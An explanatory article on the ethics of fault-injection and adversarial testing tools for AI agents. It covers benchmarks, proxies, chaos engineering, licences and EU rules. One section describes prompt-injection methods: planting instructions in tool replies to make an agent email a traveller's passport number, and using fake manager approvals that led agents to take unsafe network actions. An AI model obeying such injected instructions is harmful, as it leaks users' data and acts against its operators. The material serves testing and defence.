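# Ethical norms for releasing and using fault-injection and adversarial testing tools

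## What do fault-injection and adversarial testing tools do?

Fault injection means deliberately causing an error, delay or bad response in a system to see how the system handles it. Adversarial testing means giving a system inputs chosen to make it misbehave, as an attacker would. Engineers have long used both on ordinary hardware and software, and now also use them on AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in several steps by calling tools such as search, email or a database. System owners use these tests to find and fix weaknesses before they cause an accident or an attacker exploits them. The ethical difficulty is that someone can also use the tools on a system whose owner never agreed to a test.

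### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the vocabulary that the field still uses. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors cause no failure because they never reach the outside of the system.

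When a component fails, its failure is an external fault for whatever relies on it, so the sequence continues from one system to the next.

Suppose a travel company has an AI agent that books flights. Each booking takes five calls to an airline's API, the interface through which one program makes requests of another. The agent searches for flights, checks the fare, holds a seat, pays, and fetches the confirmation. During one booking, the airline's server stalls and a reply never arrives. The airline's service has failed, which is an external fault for the agent. If the agent concludes from the missing reply that no seats are left and stores that conclusion, it contains an error. If it then tells the traveller that the flight is full, the agent has failed too. But if it asks again and gets a proper answer, the traveller doesn't notice anything.

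### A fault injector at work

The developer would like to know which of these things the agent will do. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to study by waiting for them on a live system. If the airline's API times out once in a thousand calls, about one booking in 200 meets a timeout, and the developer has to watch some 20,000 bookings to see 100 affected ones.

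The developer puts a proxy between the agent and the airline. A proxy is a program that receives each call, passes it on, and returns the reply. This one also replaces one reply in five, chosen at random, with a timeout. To the agent, an injected timeout looks like a real one. Envoy's *Fault Injection* page documents settings that make an ordinary network proxy abort or delay a chosen percentage of requests.

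The chance that a booking meets at least one fault is easy to work out. Each call has a 0.8 chance of getting through untouched, so all five do so with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The chance of at least one timeout is therefore

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or about 67%. Roughly 150 bookings now give the developer the 100 affected cases that would otherwise have taken 20,000.

This calculation assumes that every call faces the same risk, independently of the others. Some test tools work that way. Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* (2026), for example, draws a random fault at each tool call, and its travel tasks average 5.4 calls. But real intermittent faults tend to come in bursts, as Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) note in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, where they describe MCP-Injector, their proxy for agents (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting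 agents to tools). If timeouts came in bursts at the same overall rate, they would affect fewer bookings but cause more timeouts in each.

Even the simple version gives the developer something to check against. If the agent never retries, and a single timeout is enough to sink a booking, about a third of bookings should succeed. Retries raise that figure quickly:

| Attempts allowed per call | Chance that every attempt at a call times out | Bookings in which all five calls get through |
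|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 2 | 4% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 96% |

If the agent's code allows two attempts and the developer measures 60% instead of 82%, something other than the timeouts is going wrong. The agent may be giving up early, or making up a confirmation number when it has none. Adding retries can also be enough to fix an agent. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) found that retries raised the weakest tested agent's success on timeout faults from as low as 30% to 100%.

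Retrying can buy the traveller a second ticket, though, and a timeout test is a good way to expose this danger. The proxy can cause a timeout by blocking the payment request before it reaches the airline, or by passing the request on and holding back the reply. The agent receives no reply in either case, so it cannot distinguish them, but in the second case the traveller already has a ticket.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how often this happens, using recorded AI-agent actions and a test database instead of an airline. When the reply was lost or late after the action had taken effect, the action took effect more than once in 66 of 100 trials without safeguards, and in none of 100 with them. The safeguards were a lasting record of each action, an identifier that let the database recognise a repeated request, and a check with the database after an interruption.

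When Xu switched off that last check, no duplicates appeared, but after every one of 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software could not determine whether the action had gone through. For the travel agent, a booking reference that the airline recognises would prevent a second ticket, but the agent would still have to check whether the first one exists. The full set of safeguards reduced throughput to about a seventh of the simplest configuration's. These figures come from one piece of software under faults that the experimenter scheduled, so 66 in 100 does not estimate how often live bookings are duplicated. The experiment does show that the problem is easy to produce and that known engineering can remove it.

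A timeout is easy to notice. The proxy could instead return a reply with the baggage rules missing, and the agent might carry on as if nothing had happened. Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the messages that groups of agents send one another. Among the failures for which they had complete detection records, 20.7% produced no immediate signal, and the share rose to 76.2% when the fault removed part of a message's content. A developer who tests only with crashes and timeouts will miss most of these silent failures.

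### Adversarial testing

An adversarial tester asks what a person could deliberately make the travel agent do, rather than how it copes when something goes wrong by accident. The main technique is prompt injection, which means giving a model instructions designed to produce behaviour its owner does not want.

The tester gives some of these instructions directly, by writing to the agent as a customer would and wording the message to make the agent ignore its rules and promise a fare of one euro. The tester gives others indirectly, by putting them in material that the agent reads while it works. For example, the tester might add an instruction to the fare notes in the airline's reply to email the traveller's passport number to an outside address. The traveller typed nothing unusual and may never see the instruction.

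OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit that publishes security advice, sets out a procedure for this. Testers collect known attack prompts and adapt them to the system they are testing. They pair each prompt with a way of detecting success, such as, for the passport attack, an alarm that goes off when the agent sends email outside the company. They send the prompts by the same route as normal traffic, so that the test includes any filters. Then they vary the wording, encoding or formatting to see whether the defences recognise only the familiar version. They run each test several times, because a model may refuse a prompt once and obey it the next time.

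Scanners automate much of this work by sending a model a stock of attack prompts and flagging answers that suggest an attack worked. Two open-source examples are garak, from NVIDIA, and PyRIT, from Microsoft. OWASP lists both as covering direct prompt injection and evasion, which uses inputs crafted to mislead a model into a wrong result. It classes them as tools for detection, not prevention, so the model's owner still has to fix the flaws they find.

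The numbers from fault-injection and adversarial tests mean different things. The 67% in the booking example is a probability under a stated rate of random faults, so the real risk is lower if real faults are rarer. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately and can repeat them. If a prompt succeeds once in 100 tries on average, an attacker who can send it 100 times, with the same chance each time, has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and can then keep using whatever that success yields. OWASP therefore tells testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks, and to treat an attack as likely wherever outsiders have direct access to the input.

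Still, the technical boundary between the two is blurry. Avižienis and colleagues classify an attack as a malicious external fault. A lost reply has the same effect on the agent whether the airline's server crashed or a saboteur cut the connection. Some tools cover both kinds of fault. AgentCheck, for example, injects hidden instructions as well as timeouts, while Iannillo and colleagues limit their injector to everyday production problems and exclude attacks. A tool's "reliability" or "security" label is therefore a weak guide to what someone could do with it.

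### Controlling the path and reaching the input

The access that a tool requires is a better guide. The timeout proxy does nothing until somebody routes the agent's calls through it, either by changing the address the agent sends them to or by altering the code that makes them. The instructions for Shopify's *Toxiproxy*, a program that simulates bad network conditions, have users configure their own application to send its test connections through the proxy. A person who can do that normally runs the application already and could simply switch it off. A stranger who downloads the same program can do almost nothing to the travel company with it, because the company's agent does not send its calls to the stranger's computer.

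A prompt-based attack requires much less access. Anyone who can open an account with the travel company, or type into the chat box on its website, can send the agent the same prompts its testers use. PyRIT can work through the API that OpenAI offers to outside customers, so its users need no special position inside the system under attack. Planting hidden instructions may not even require an account. OWASP advises testers to plant them through routes open to a real attacker, such as a wiki edit, a comment on a support ticket or a web page that the system collects. This takes more effort than typing into a chat box, since the attacker has to find such a place and alter it unnoticed, but it does not require control of the agent or its connections.

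This contrast usually holds, but there are exceptions. An intruder who has broken into the company's network could install a proxy there, although the break-in would then be the larger problem. An employee may be technically able to reroute the agent's calls but not have permission to do so.

The proxy also has no control over a request after forwarding it. If it passes a payment request to the real airline and withholds the reply, the agent may retry and buy a second real ticket. The developer's right to disturb the agent does not entitle anyone to tie up the airline's seats.

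### Permission, and two separate questions

Whether a test is acceptable thus depends on where it runs and who has agreed to it. A *production system* is one in live use by real users. A *staging environment* is a copy kept for tests, without real users. *Pre-deployment testing* takes place before a system goes into live use. Avižienis and colleagues similarly separate a development phase from a use phase, which begins when the system passes its acceptance tests and starts serving users. But they also count every later repair and modification as development, so finding and removing faults continues after a system goes live. Some companies inject faults into production systems, a practice that engineers call chaos engineering.

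*Authorisation is* permission from whoever has the right to give it, for stated targets, methods and times. Its *scope* is the list of targets and methods it covers. The travel company might authorise its developer to inject timeouts into the staging copy of the booking agent for one week. That scope includes the agent and the proxy but not the airline's live API, which the travel company could not add because it has no right to authorise tests on it. A *penetration test*, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, needs the same kind of permission, because the same actions without it are an intrusion.

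A staging environment can still affect the outside world if it is connected to live systems. OWASP recommends testing with the same model versions, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. An attack that fails against a weaker copy may still succeed against the live agent. But a staging agent with production permissions can send real email and spend real money, which can harm *third parties*, meaning anyone affected by a test who neither runs it nor agreed to it. In the example, they include the airline and the passenger who finds the last seat gone.

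Whether a tool's author may release it, and in what form, is a separate ethical question from how someone may use it. A user can name the target, ask for permission and limit the damage before starting. The author has to decide on behalf of people they will never meet, and can publish the tool openly, give it only to vetted users (a *gated release*) or keep it private. Answering one question does not settle the other. A tester who attacks the travel agent with the company's permission has used the prompts properly, but if they publish the successful prompts before the company has fixed the flaw, anyone with an account can use them. The timeout proxy is far safer to publish, but a careless developer can still run it against live payments.

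## What do the authors of fault-injection benchmarks allow and forbid?

Research groups published a series of fault injectors for AI agents in 2026, many as part of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. Some authors state in their papers who should use the tool and on what. Authors also limit a tool through its design and its licence, the legal permission for others to copy and use the code. The written rule, the software and the licence often allow different things.

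### A rule in two sentences

Gupta's ReliabilityBench, released in January 2026, gives an agent small jobs in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Code wrapped around each tool injects the faults. When the agent calls a tool, this wrapper draws a random number to decide whether to inject a fault, and which kind. If a retry could fix the fault, as with a timeout, the wrapper returns an error message without running the tool. If a retry wouldn't fix it, as with a changed data format, the wrapper runs the tool and alters the reply. If no fault is selected, the call goes through normally. Users can set the fault rate to zero or to about 7.5%, 17.5% or 27.5% of calls.

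ReliabilityBench also rewords the tasks by swapping in synonyms, reordering the instructions, adding irrelevant details, or having the user correct a request halfway through. These changes don't alter the right outcome, so the benchmark can check the final state of its records, for example whether a passenger named Bob has a confirmed seat on the cheapest flight.

Gupta ran 1,280 trials with two models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. With Gemini, the success rate fell from 96.9% on the original tasks to 88.1% on the most heavily reworded ones. Injected faults had a similar effect, lowering reliability by 7.5% for a simple agent design and by 10% for one that reflects on its mistakes. The comparison between kinds of fault is much less certain because each kind had only 80 trials. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of trials with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits (refusals because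 the agent has made too many requests), a difference of only four failures. Both models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

In the two-sentence ethics section of the ReliabilityBench paper, Gupta states that the benchmark is meant for evaluation, not for generating attacks on deployed systems. Gupta restricts the fault injection framework to "pre-deployment testing" and rules out using it to find vulnerabilities in production systems "without authorization".

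As shipped, the wrapper could hardly break this rule. It acts only on tools inside a program the user is already running, and the travel task uses a list in the computer's memory instead of a real airline. In one example, that list holds two flights from London to Paris. The rule matters mainly for an owner who attaches the wrapper to the real tools of a live product. Some faults alter the reply after the tool has run, so they could cause duplicate bookings, as a lost reply can.

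The reworded tasks are only text, so anyone could paste them into the chat window of a travel company's agent and note which wordings make it fail. Gupta's second sentence restricts only the fault injection framework, so the only barrier to this is the statement of purpose in the first sentence. A ban on rewording would also be hard to define, because real customers send muddled requests and correct themselves, and a single reworded request looks no different from theirs. But a script that sends a thousand reworded requests to find the agent's weak points is clearly a test.

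The second sentence is also unclear about whether authorised tests on production systems are allowed. "Only for pre-deployment testing" excludes them, but "without authorization" suggests that permission would be enough.

### Tests that make real calls

Mazumder and Lia released AgentCheck in July 2026 for developers to test their own agents, with real tools if they wish. It offers 12 types of fault. Four are breakdowns, such as timeouts and refused permissions, and four are bad data, such as stale or contradictory answers. The other four are attacks: an instruction hidden in a tool's reply, one hidden in a tool's description, a planted false claim, and an instruction to send the user's data to an attacker.

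AgentCheck first runs the agent without any fault and stores every reply from its tools. It then reruns the task with the stored replies, changing one of them. The developer can turn on a possible fix and repeat the run with the same fault to see whether the fix works.

In their ethics statement, Mazumder and Lia write that AgentCheck injects faults only in runs the developer starts, against a bundled example or the developer's own choice of server, and never targets a third party's system. They also warn that the first, fault-free run makes real tool calls. If the travel agent books a flight in that run, the company has bought a ticket. They therefore intend live comparisons for servers that are read-only or in a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems, and they leave whoever deploys the server to isolate any destructive tools.

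The danger continues after the fault-free run. AgentCheck has stored replies only for calls the agent made in that run, and once the agent departs from its earlier path, later calls go to the live server. For example, if the planted instruction asks the agent to email an invoice to an outside address, an agent that obeys makes a new call, and a working email tool on the server can send the invoice outside the company. The same sandbox would prevent this, but a developer who thought the warning applied only to the first run might remove the sandbox too early.

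The promise about third parties also needs a careful reading, because a user can enter a server's address without owning the server. Many companies' agents rely on servers that other firms run. AgentCheck alters replies on their way back to the agent, so the faults never reach those firms, but the firms still have to handle the calls like any others.

Mazumder and Lia accept that their attack scenarios are dual-use, meaning useful for both protecting and attacking systems. They argue in defence that the scenarios reproduce failures other researchers had already published. Their results support this fairly well. They adapted the poisoned tool descriptions and the data-theft instructions from MCPTox, an earlier benchmark, and wrote the hidden instructions and false claims themselves. Across the five agents they tested, the adapted attacks caused 15 failures in 100 trials, and the newly written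 ones caused one. The new material would therefore have given an attacker little that MCPTox did not already offer, at least against those agents.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) uses no live calls. It tests agents that help to run computer networks, and its six tools are mock-ups, including one that supposedly changes a network's configuration. When an agent calls a tool, the software only records the choice, so even a disastrous decision affects no network.

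The tests plant instructions in material such as fault tickets and chat messages. When nothing checked their choices, the three small open models chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of 240 attack trials. Attacks that imitated authority, for example with a fake approval from a manager, succeeded in 97.5% of trials, compared with 67.5% for blunter attacks. The mock tools keep the experiment harmless, but someone could still copy the text of an attack into a real company's ticket system without the benchmark's software. Shayoni and colleagues also tested a defence, a program that lets a change through only if a separate, trusted record shows that somebody approved it. With that check in place, no unsafe action went through in the 240 trials, and all 30 trials with properly approved changes still succeeded. This result depends on attackers being unable to alter the approval record.

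Mock tools may behave more simply than real software. Sachin Gupta's *AgentFaultBench* (2026) avoids this by using a real installation of GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track problems. The experimenter owns the installation and keeps it isolated, and agents create real files and issues there. The ethics statement is more exact than most about where the faults go. They affect the software around the GitLab installation, not the companies that supply the AI models or any customer's data, though those companies do receive ordinary paid requests. The statement also requires future sets of tasks drawn from real operations to document consent, data handling and what may be released. None of the other statements requires a record of consent, though this requirement applies only to tasks that do not exist yet.

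### Defaults and tags

Developers can leave a fault injector on by mistake. To guard against this, Iannillo and colleagues designed MCP-Injector, a proxy released in October 2026, to pass every call through unchanged by default. It injects faults only after the user chooses a fault profile, and the user can turn it off entirely with one setting.

A small fault can have a large effect in an agent system. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Runs took 48 seconds longer on average. The median increase was only about 14 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average increase, and some of the difference may be normal variation between runs. Even so, such a delay would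 be unwelcome if it were left in a live product after a test.

MCP-Injector also adds a header, a short label sent with the reply, to every response it has tampered with. A logging program that recognises the label can separate injected faults from real ones. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool similarly marks each injected fault in the record of the run, along with its type and the rule that triggered it.

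*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests how useful such labels are. The researchers injected ten types of fault into five agent systems on their own machines, removed every marker of the injection from the records, and asked AI models to work out what had gone wrong. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault as its first guess in 24.8% of the faulty runs. When the fault overrode a guardrail, a check that should have blocked a forbidden request, the model included it among its top three guesses in one case out of 25. An engineer who knows the system might do better than a general-purpose model, but if a forgotten test were causing trouble, a label would identify it immediately.

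The label helps only while people leave it in place. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to strip their markers, which would have given away the answers, but a saboteur could remove a label just as easily.

Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this kind of misuse. They write that an attacker "already positioned on the MCP path", between an agent and its tools, could use their proxy to fabricate errors, delay or drop replies, and alter data. They also point out that the proxy cannot attack other people's servers or steal passwords. An attacker in that position could easily write a crude version, but MCP-Injector would add a ready-made mixture of believable faults, modelled on problems that users of real tools had reported. In the experiments, that mixture cut the agents' average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a drop that a victim might well blame on unreliable software.

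The proxy also creates a risk when its users mean no harm. It has access to all the data that passes between the agent and its tools, so a badly secured copy could expose that data to an intruder. Iannillo and colleagues document only pre-deployment use in staging environments, and their usage note restricts the tool to research and dependability evaluation.

Some projects only describe a purpose, which shows users what the tool is good for but doesn't forbid any use. The website of AgentChaos, a package with 65 fault configurations, describes it as a way for developers to evaluate an agent "before deployment". The user supplies the agent and adds a line of code to it, and the package then interferes with the AI model's replies. The same line would work in a live product. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) likewise presents its fault injector as a way to evaluate the reliability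 of groups of agents.

### What each restraint binds

The restraints differ most in what it takes to get round them.

| Restraint | Example | What it binds | How a user gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the paper | Gupta's two sentences on ReliabilityBench | Readers who choose to comply | By ignoring it, or never reading the paper |
| Documentation | The staging-only instructions and usage note of Iannillo and colleagues | Users who follow the instructions | By ignoring it, or deleting the file from a copy |
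| Default setting | MCP-Injector's pass-through mode | Anyone who has not yet chosen a fault profile | By changing the configuration |
| Label on injected faults | MCP-Injector's header | Nobody, but it helps the owner trace a fault | By deleting the code that adds it |
| Technical limit in the tool | The mock tools of Shayoni and colleagues | What the benchmark can reach as shipped | By connecting real tools, which takes some programming |
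| Technical limit in the target | Agents send calls through a proxy only if someone configures them to | Anyone without control of the agent or its connections | By gaining that control; editing the injector does not help |
| Permissive licence | The MIT licence that Mazumder and Lia chose for AgentCheck | How people copy and pass on the code | There is no limit on purpose to get round |

Most of these restraints work well against carelessness. A default setting prevents accidents even when the user has read nothing. The restraints are weak against a determined user, who can edit all the code. The exception is the limit in the target, which no change to the injector can remove. Timeout proxies benefit from this limit, though their developers did nothing to create it.

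Attack prompts and reworded tasks have no such protection. Once they are public, the author's request is often the only limit on their use, so it would make sense for authors to write their most careful rules for this text. Gupta instead explicitly restricts the fault injector and gives only a general statement of purpose for everything else.

### Why an open-source licence cannot carry the rule

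An author who wants a rule to be more than a request might consider putting it in the licence. Copyright law gives a program's author control over copying it, and a licence gives other people permission, which they can lose if they break its conditions.

AgentCheck and AgentChaos both carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software "without restriction", as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Iannillo and colleagues released MCP-Injector's code under Apache 2.0, which also permits use of the contributors' patents and requires people who pass the code on to include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Neither licence restricts the purpose of use, so an intruder in somebody else's network has the same permission from the author as an engineer testing a staging copy, though the intruder may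 still be committing a crime.

The usage note in MCP-Injector restricts the tool to research and dependability evaluation, but the Apache 2.0 licence permits anyone to use the code for any purpose. The note is probably a request. If Iannillo and colleagues meant it as a binding condition, they would be offering the code on terms different from Apache 2.0, and a company's lawyers would want to know which terms applied. Their fault data is licensed under CC-BY-4.0, which also allows any use that credits the source.

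An author can add a ban to the MIT text, but that makes it a different licence. The programmer Douglas Crockford did this in the early 2000s with software for JSON, a common data format, adding a sentence that required people to use the software for good and not for evil. By Crockford's account, IBM's lawyers asked for an exemption because they could not vouch for what IBM's customers might do, and Crockford granted it. In 2016 the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of open-source projects, stopped allowing those projects to include code under this licence. The clause is not known to have prevented any misuse, and it created work for people who wanted to comply.

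Restricting how people use a program also conflicts with a principle of open-source licensing. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria that most of the software industry accepts as the meaning of "open source". The sixth criterion says that a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. A licence that allowed only pre-deployment testing would fail this criterion, and so would one that banned attacks, even though few people would defend attacks. The drafters wanted users to be able to combine thousands of programs without checking each author's views on how people should use them.

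An author who gives up the open-source label can ban certain uses. The best-known licences of this kind, Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), give broad permission to use and modify a model or program but include a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passes on the work, or something derived from it, has to pass on the same list. The BigScience research project released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion followed a few weeks later. The published lists forbid uses such as breaking the law, exploiting children and spreading harmful falsehoods. For a fault injector, an author could write a shorter list that forbids running the tool on any system without its owner's permission.

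Copyright owners are the main ones who could enforce such a term. In ReliabilityBench's case that would probably be Gupta, and in other cases a university or an employer. The travel company whose agent someone attacked is not a party to the licence and usually could not sue under it, so it would have to rely on other law.

A copyright owner who sued in the United States would face mixed precedents. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a developer of open-source model railway software could enforce licence conditions through copyright law. Those conditions concerned crediting the author and identifying changes, which are closely tied to copying. In 2010 another appeals court ruled on a program that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, against the game's terms of use. It held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to a right that copyright protects,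 such as copying. A ban on aiming a tool at strangers' systems looks more like the game's rule than the railway software's conditions. The owner might still have a claim for breach of contract, but would have to prove that the user had agreed to a contract and show what the owner had lost.

Before taking legal action, the owner would have to learn of the misuse and identify the person and the tool. An injected timeout can't be traced to the tool once someone has deleted its label. Few academics have the money or time for such a case, especially against a user in another country.

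The licence would be even weaker for attack prompts, because copyright protects a text's wording but not its ideas. Someone who reads a fake approval in a benchmark can write a new one in different words without copying anything the licence controls.

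## Is the line drawn by the stage of deployment or by permission?

Gupta's rule for ReliabilityBench refers both to whether the system being tested is already in live use and to whether its owner has agreed to the test. Either can be true without the other, and all four combinations have happened.

| | With the owner's permission | Without the owner's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Zhou and colleagues disrupt messages between AI agents on their own testbed | Security researchers attack prototype iPhones taken from factories |
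| After deployment | Netflix shuts down its own servers while customers are watching | An anonymous researcher logs in to about 420,000 strangers' devices |

Zhou and colleagues ran the agents they disrupted, and their injector did not interfere with traffic to or from the model providers. The iPhone example comes from a 2019 investigation by the news site Motherboard, which described a trade in unfinished phones smuggled out of factories. These phones lacked some of the usual protections, so researchers could use them to study code that is inaccessible on finished iPhones. No customer had used them, but Apple had not agreed to the tests. The 420,000 devices were mostly home routers and similar equipment with a default password or none. The researcher used them to scan the whole internet in 2012 and later released the results for anyone to use.

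A rule that allowed all pre-deployment testing and nothing else would forbid Netflix's tests and permit the tests on the smuggled phones, which is nearly the opposite of what most people would want.

### Breaking a live service on purpose

Netflix's practice began with Chaos Monkey, a program that picks servers at random and shuts them down while they are serving customers. It runs only in working hours, so that engineers are there to respond. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that Netflix's engineers came to design every service to survive the loss of a server. The company then extended the idea to other faults and named the method chaos engineering.

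Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, work through an example. One Netflix service remembers where each viewer stopped watching. The engineers believe that if this bookmark service fails, people can still watch, but will have to find their place again. They test the belief in five steps:

1. They choose a measure of normal service, which they call the steady state. Netflix counts how many videos start each second, because this number follows a predictable daily pattern and shows whether customers can watch anything.
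2. They state a hypothesis: viewers without bookmarks will start about as many videos as viewers with them.
3. They limit the *blast radius*, the share of users and systems that the experiment can harm if it goes wrong. The software picks 1% of active users at random to receive the fault and another 1% as a control group. If the part of Netflix that requests bookmarks runs on 180 servers, the software sets up two extra servers for each group.
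4. The software makes every bookmark request from the first group fail, and the engineers compare the two groups.
5. If customers suffer too much, the software stops the experiment early. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data is about five minutes old, so the engineers built a separate count of video starts that updates every second.

*Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of how companies use the method, recommends that the team agree on the hypothesis beforehand and not change it. Otherwise the team could respond to a bad result by redefining what counts as normal.

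Netflix also runs experiments only on weekdays from nine to five, and limits their combined effect to 5% of the traffic in any of its three regions. The software that automatically generates experiments skips those likely to hurt customers, such as tests of a service with no fallback, since engineers can fix a known weakness without testing it on viewers first.

Limiting the harm became a formal principle only later. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues mentioned restricting a fault to some users as a precaution, but did not include it among their four principles. By March 2019 the Principles of Chaos Engineering, a public statement of the method, included a fifth, "Minimize Blast Radius", which obliges engineers to contain the damage. In O'Reilly's *Chapter 7. Minimize Blast Radius*, part of a book on chaos engineering, the engineers give good reason for the principle. They admit that some experiments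 meant for a small share of users set off cascading failures and reached more people than intended, and that they had to make emergency stops.

An automatic stop can also miss a fault that completely cuts off a small share of users. Suppose a fault makes Netflix unusable on a brand of television that 0.5% of viewers own. Video starts in the group exposed to the fault fall by only about 0.5%, which ordinary variation can hide. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues describe this problem but have not solved it. Including more owners of rare devices would make the fault easier to detect, but would also expose more of them to it. Counting errors instead of video starts doesn't help much, because a single malfunctioning device can produce so many errors that the engineers had to raise the error threshold for stopping substantially.

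### Why not use a copy?

Advocates of chaos engineering argue that a staging environment cannot replace production. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues say that Netflix could not reproduce its entire system for a test, and that even a complete copy would differ slightly in configuration and have simulated customers who behave differently from real ones. They give the example of a cache (a store of recent responses) that saves a service's temporary error as if it were a valid response, then returns it to other parts of the system that make the same request. Testing each part separately would not reveal this problem.

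The argument that staging can miss faults is convincing, but the evidence that production tests find them is weaker. Netflix's automated experiments uncovered several badly set timeouts and some services that were more critical than their owners had intended, but the engineers did not check whether staging would have found the same faults. They spotted some inconsistent timeouts without any experiment, by displaying the settings side by side. Production tests also miss faults. One experiment showed that Netflix could cope when a particular service returned errors, but the company still had an incident in which that service's servers were all missing from the internal directory, a kind of failure the injection tool could not imitate.

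The possible harm also matters, since paying twice for a ticket is a much more serious problem for a traveller than losing a bookmark is for a viewer. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues accept that engineers must weigh realism against the risk of harm. Netflix simulates the loss of a whole Amazon data-centre region by sending its own customers to other regions. It cannot shut down the region itself, and many other companies depend on that region.

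### Live tests that the law requires

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires many of Europe's largest financial firms to test their live production systems. Firms that the authorities select must normally undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, in which testers imitate attackers who might realistically target the firm.

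The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure. It acknowledges that such a test can crash critical systems or destroy data, so it attaches detailed conditions to permission. The firm's management body and the financial authority must both approve a written scope. The firm must also assess possible harm to third parties and the financial system. Outside testers need insurance and at least five references. They may not add systems to the scope without authorisation, and they may not intentionally interrupt critical functions. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly reports to a small control team whose leader can suspend the test. Afterwards the testers remove their malware and securely delete any passwords they captured.

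The firm's own defenders are not supposed to know about the test until the attack phase ends, because staff who expect an attack behave differently. Authorisation therefore requires that somebody with the right to decide knows about the test and that somebody can stop it, but it does not require everyone affected to know.

### The AI Act's exemption

The EU AI Act seems to draw the line at deployment. Article 2(8), as adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development of AI systems from the Act before they go on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and exempt work must still comply with other EU law.

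A prototype can therefore be years from sale and still fall under the Act once its developer tests it on real people. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 60 requires approval from a national authority and, with a narrow exception for law enforcement, the informed consent of the people involved. The developer also needs a plan that describes the test's objectives, methods, locations, the people covered, and its period, according to *Article 60* in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the text. This plan is much like the scope of a penetration test. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in certain other regulated products if they adopt a framework for them.

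The exemption frees developers from duties under the AI Act, but it doesn't give anyone the right to test someone else's system. A travel company that overloads an airline's API a week before launching its agent would still be liable to the airline and could face prosecution.

### Whose permission?

The travel company can authorise tests only on what it controls. But it rents its servers from a cloud provider, buys flight data from an airline and serves travellers, so a test of its agent may affect all of them.

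Cloud providers give much of their permission in advance, through published rules. As these stood in 2025, Amazon Web Services let customers run penetration tests without asking on their own resources in listed services, including virtual servers and databases. It banned floods of requests, and customers had to apply before running network stress tests above one gigabit per second for more than a minute. Simulated denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a system with traffic, had a separate policy. Microsoft has not required prior approval for penetration tests on its Azure cloud since 2017. It forbade denial-of-service testing and any attempt on other customers' systems, but encouraged load tests that imitate normal business traffic, including surges. Google Cloud did not require notice of penetration tests either, if customers followed its acceptable use policy and affected only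 their own projects.

These rules depend on who owns the target and how much strain the test puts on equipment that customers share, not on whether the customer's system is live. AWS would object to a flood from a staging environment as much as to one from production.

Suppliers are a harder problem, which DORA addresses through contracts. A financial firm's contract with a technology supplier that supports its critical functions must require the supplier to cooperate in these penetration tests. If a test could damage the service that the supplier gives to customers outside DORA, or expose their data, the firm and the supplier can agree that the supplier will hire the tester for a pooled test covering several financial firms. The firm's permission is therefore not enough to put the supplier's other customers at risk. A travel company has no such law to rely on, so it would have to read the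 airline's terms or ask the airline.

Engineers rarely ask users for permission before testing on them. Netflix's software chooses viewers at random, and the published procedure has no step for asking them. Its engineers defend this by saying that a few customers suffer a little so that everyone avoids a large outage. That is reasonable when each viewer has the same small chance of being picked, shares in the benefit, and loses nothing that a reload won't restore. It would not justify an airline test that sold one passenger's seat to another. The case for deciding on users' behalf weakens as the possible harm becomes greater and more lasting.

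### Two ways to get the same error

Suppose the airline allows the travel company 600 calls a minute and refuses any more until the next minute. The developer wants to know whether the agent waits after a refusal or keeps trying.

The developer can have the proxy return the refusal without forwarding the agent's call. The airline receives nothing, so this cannot cause the double booking that withholding a reply can. Netflix's software generally works the same way, returning an error to the calling service without affecting the service being called.

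Alternatively, the developer can write a script that calls the airline until it refuses. Say the script sends 1,000 calls a minute, while the company's live agent, which shares the same allowance, sends 200. Together they make 20 calls a second and use up the allowance in 30 seconds:

600 ÷ 20 = 30.

For the rest of the minute, the airline refuses every request from the company, including about 100 calls for paying customers, enough for 20 bookings. The airline has also answered 500 pointless requests and had to reject another 500.

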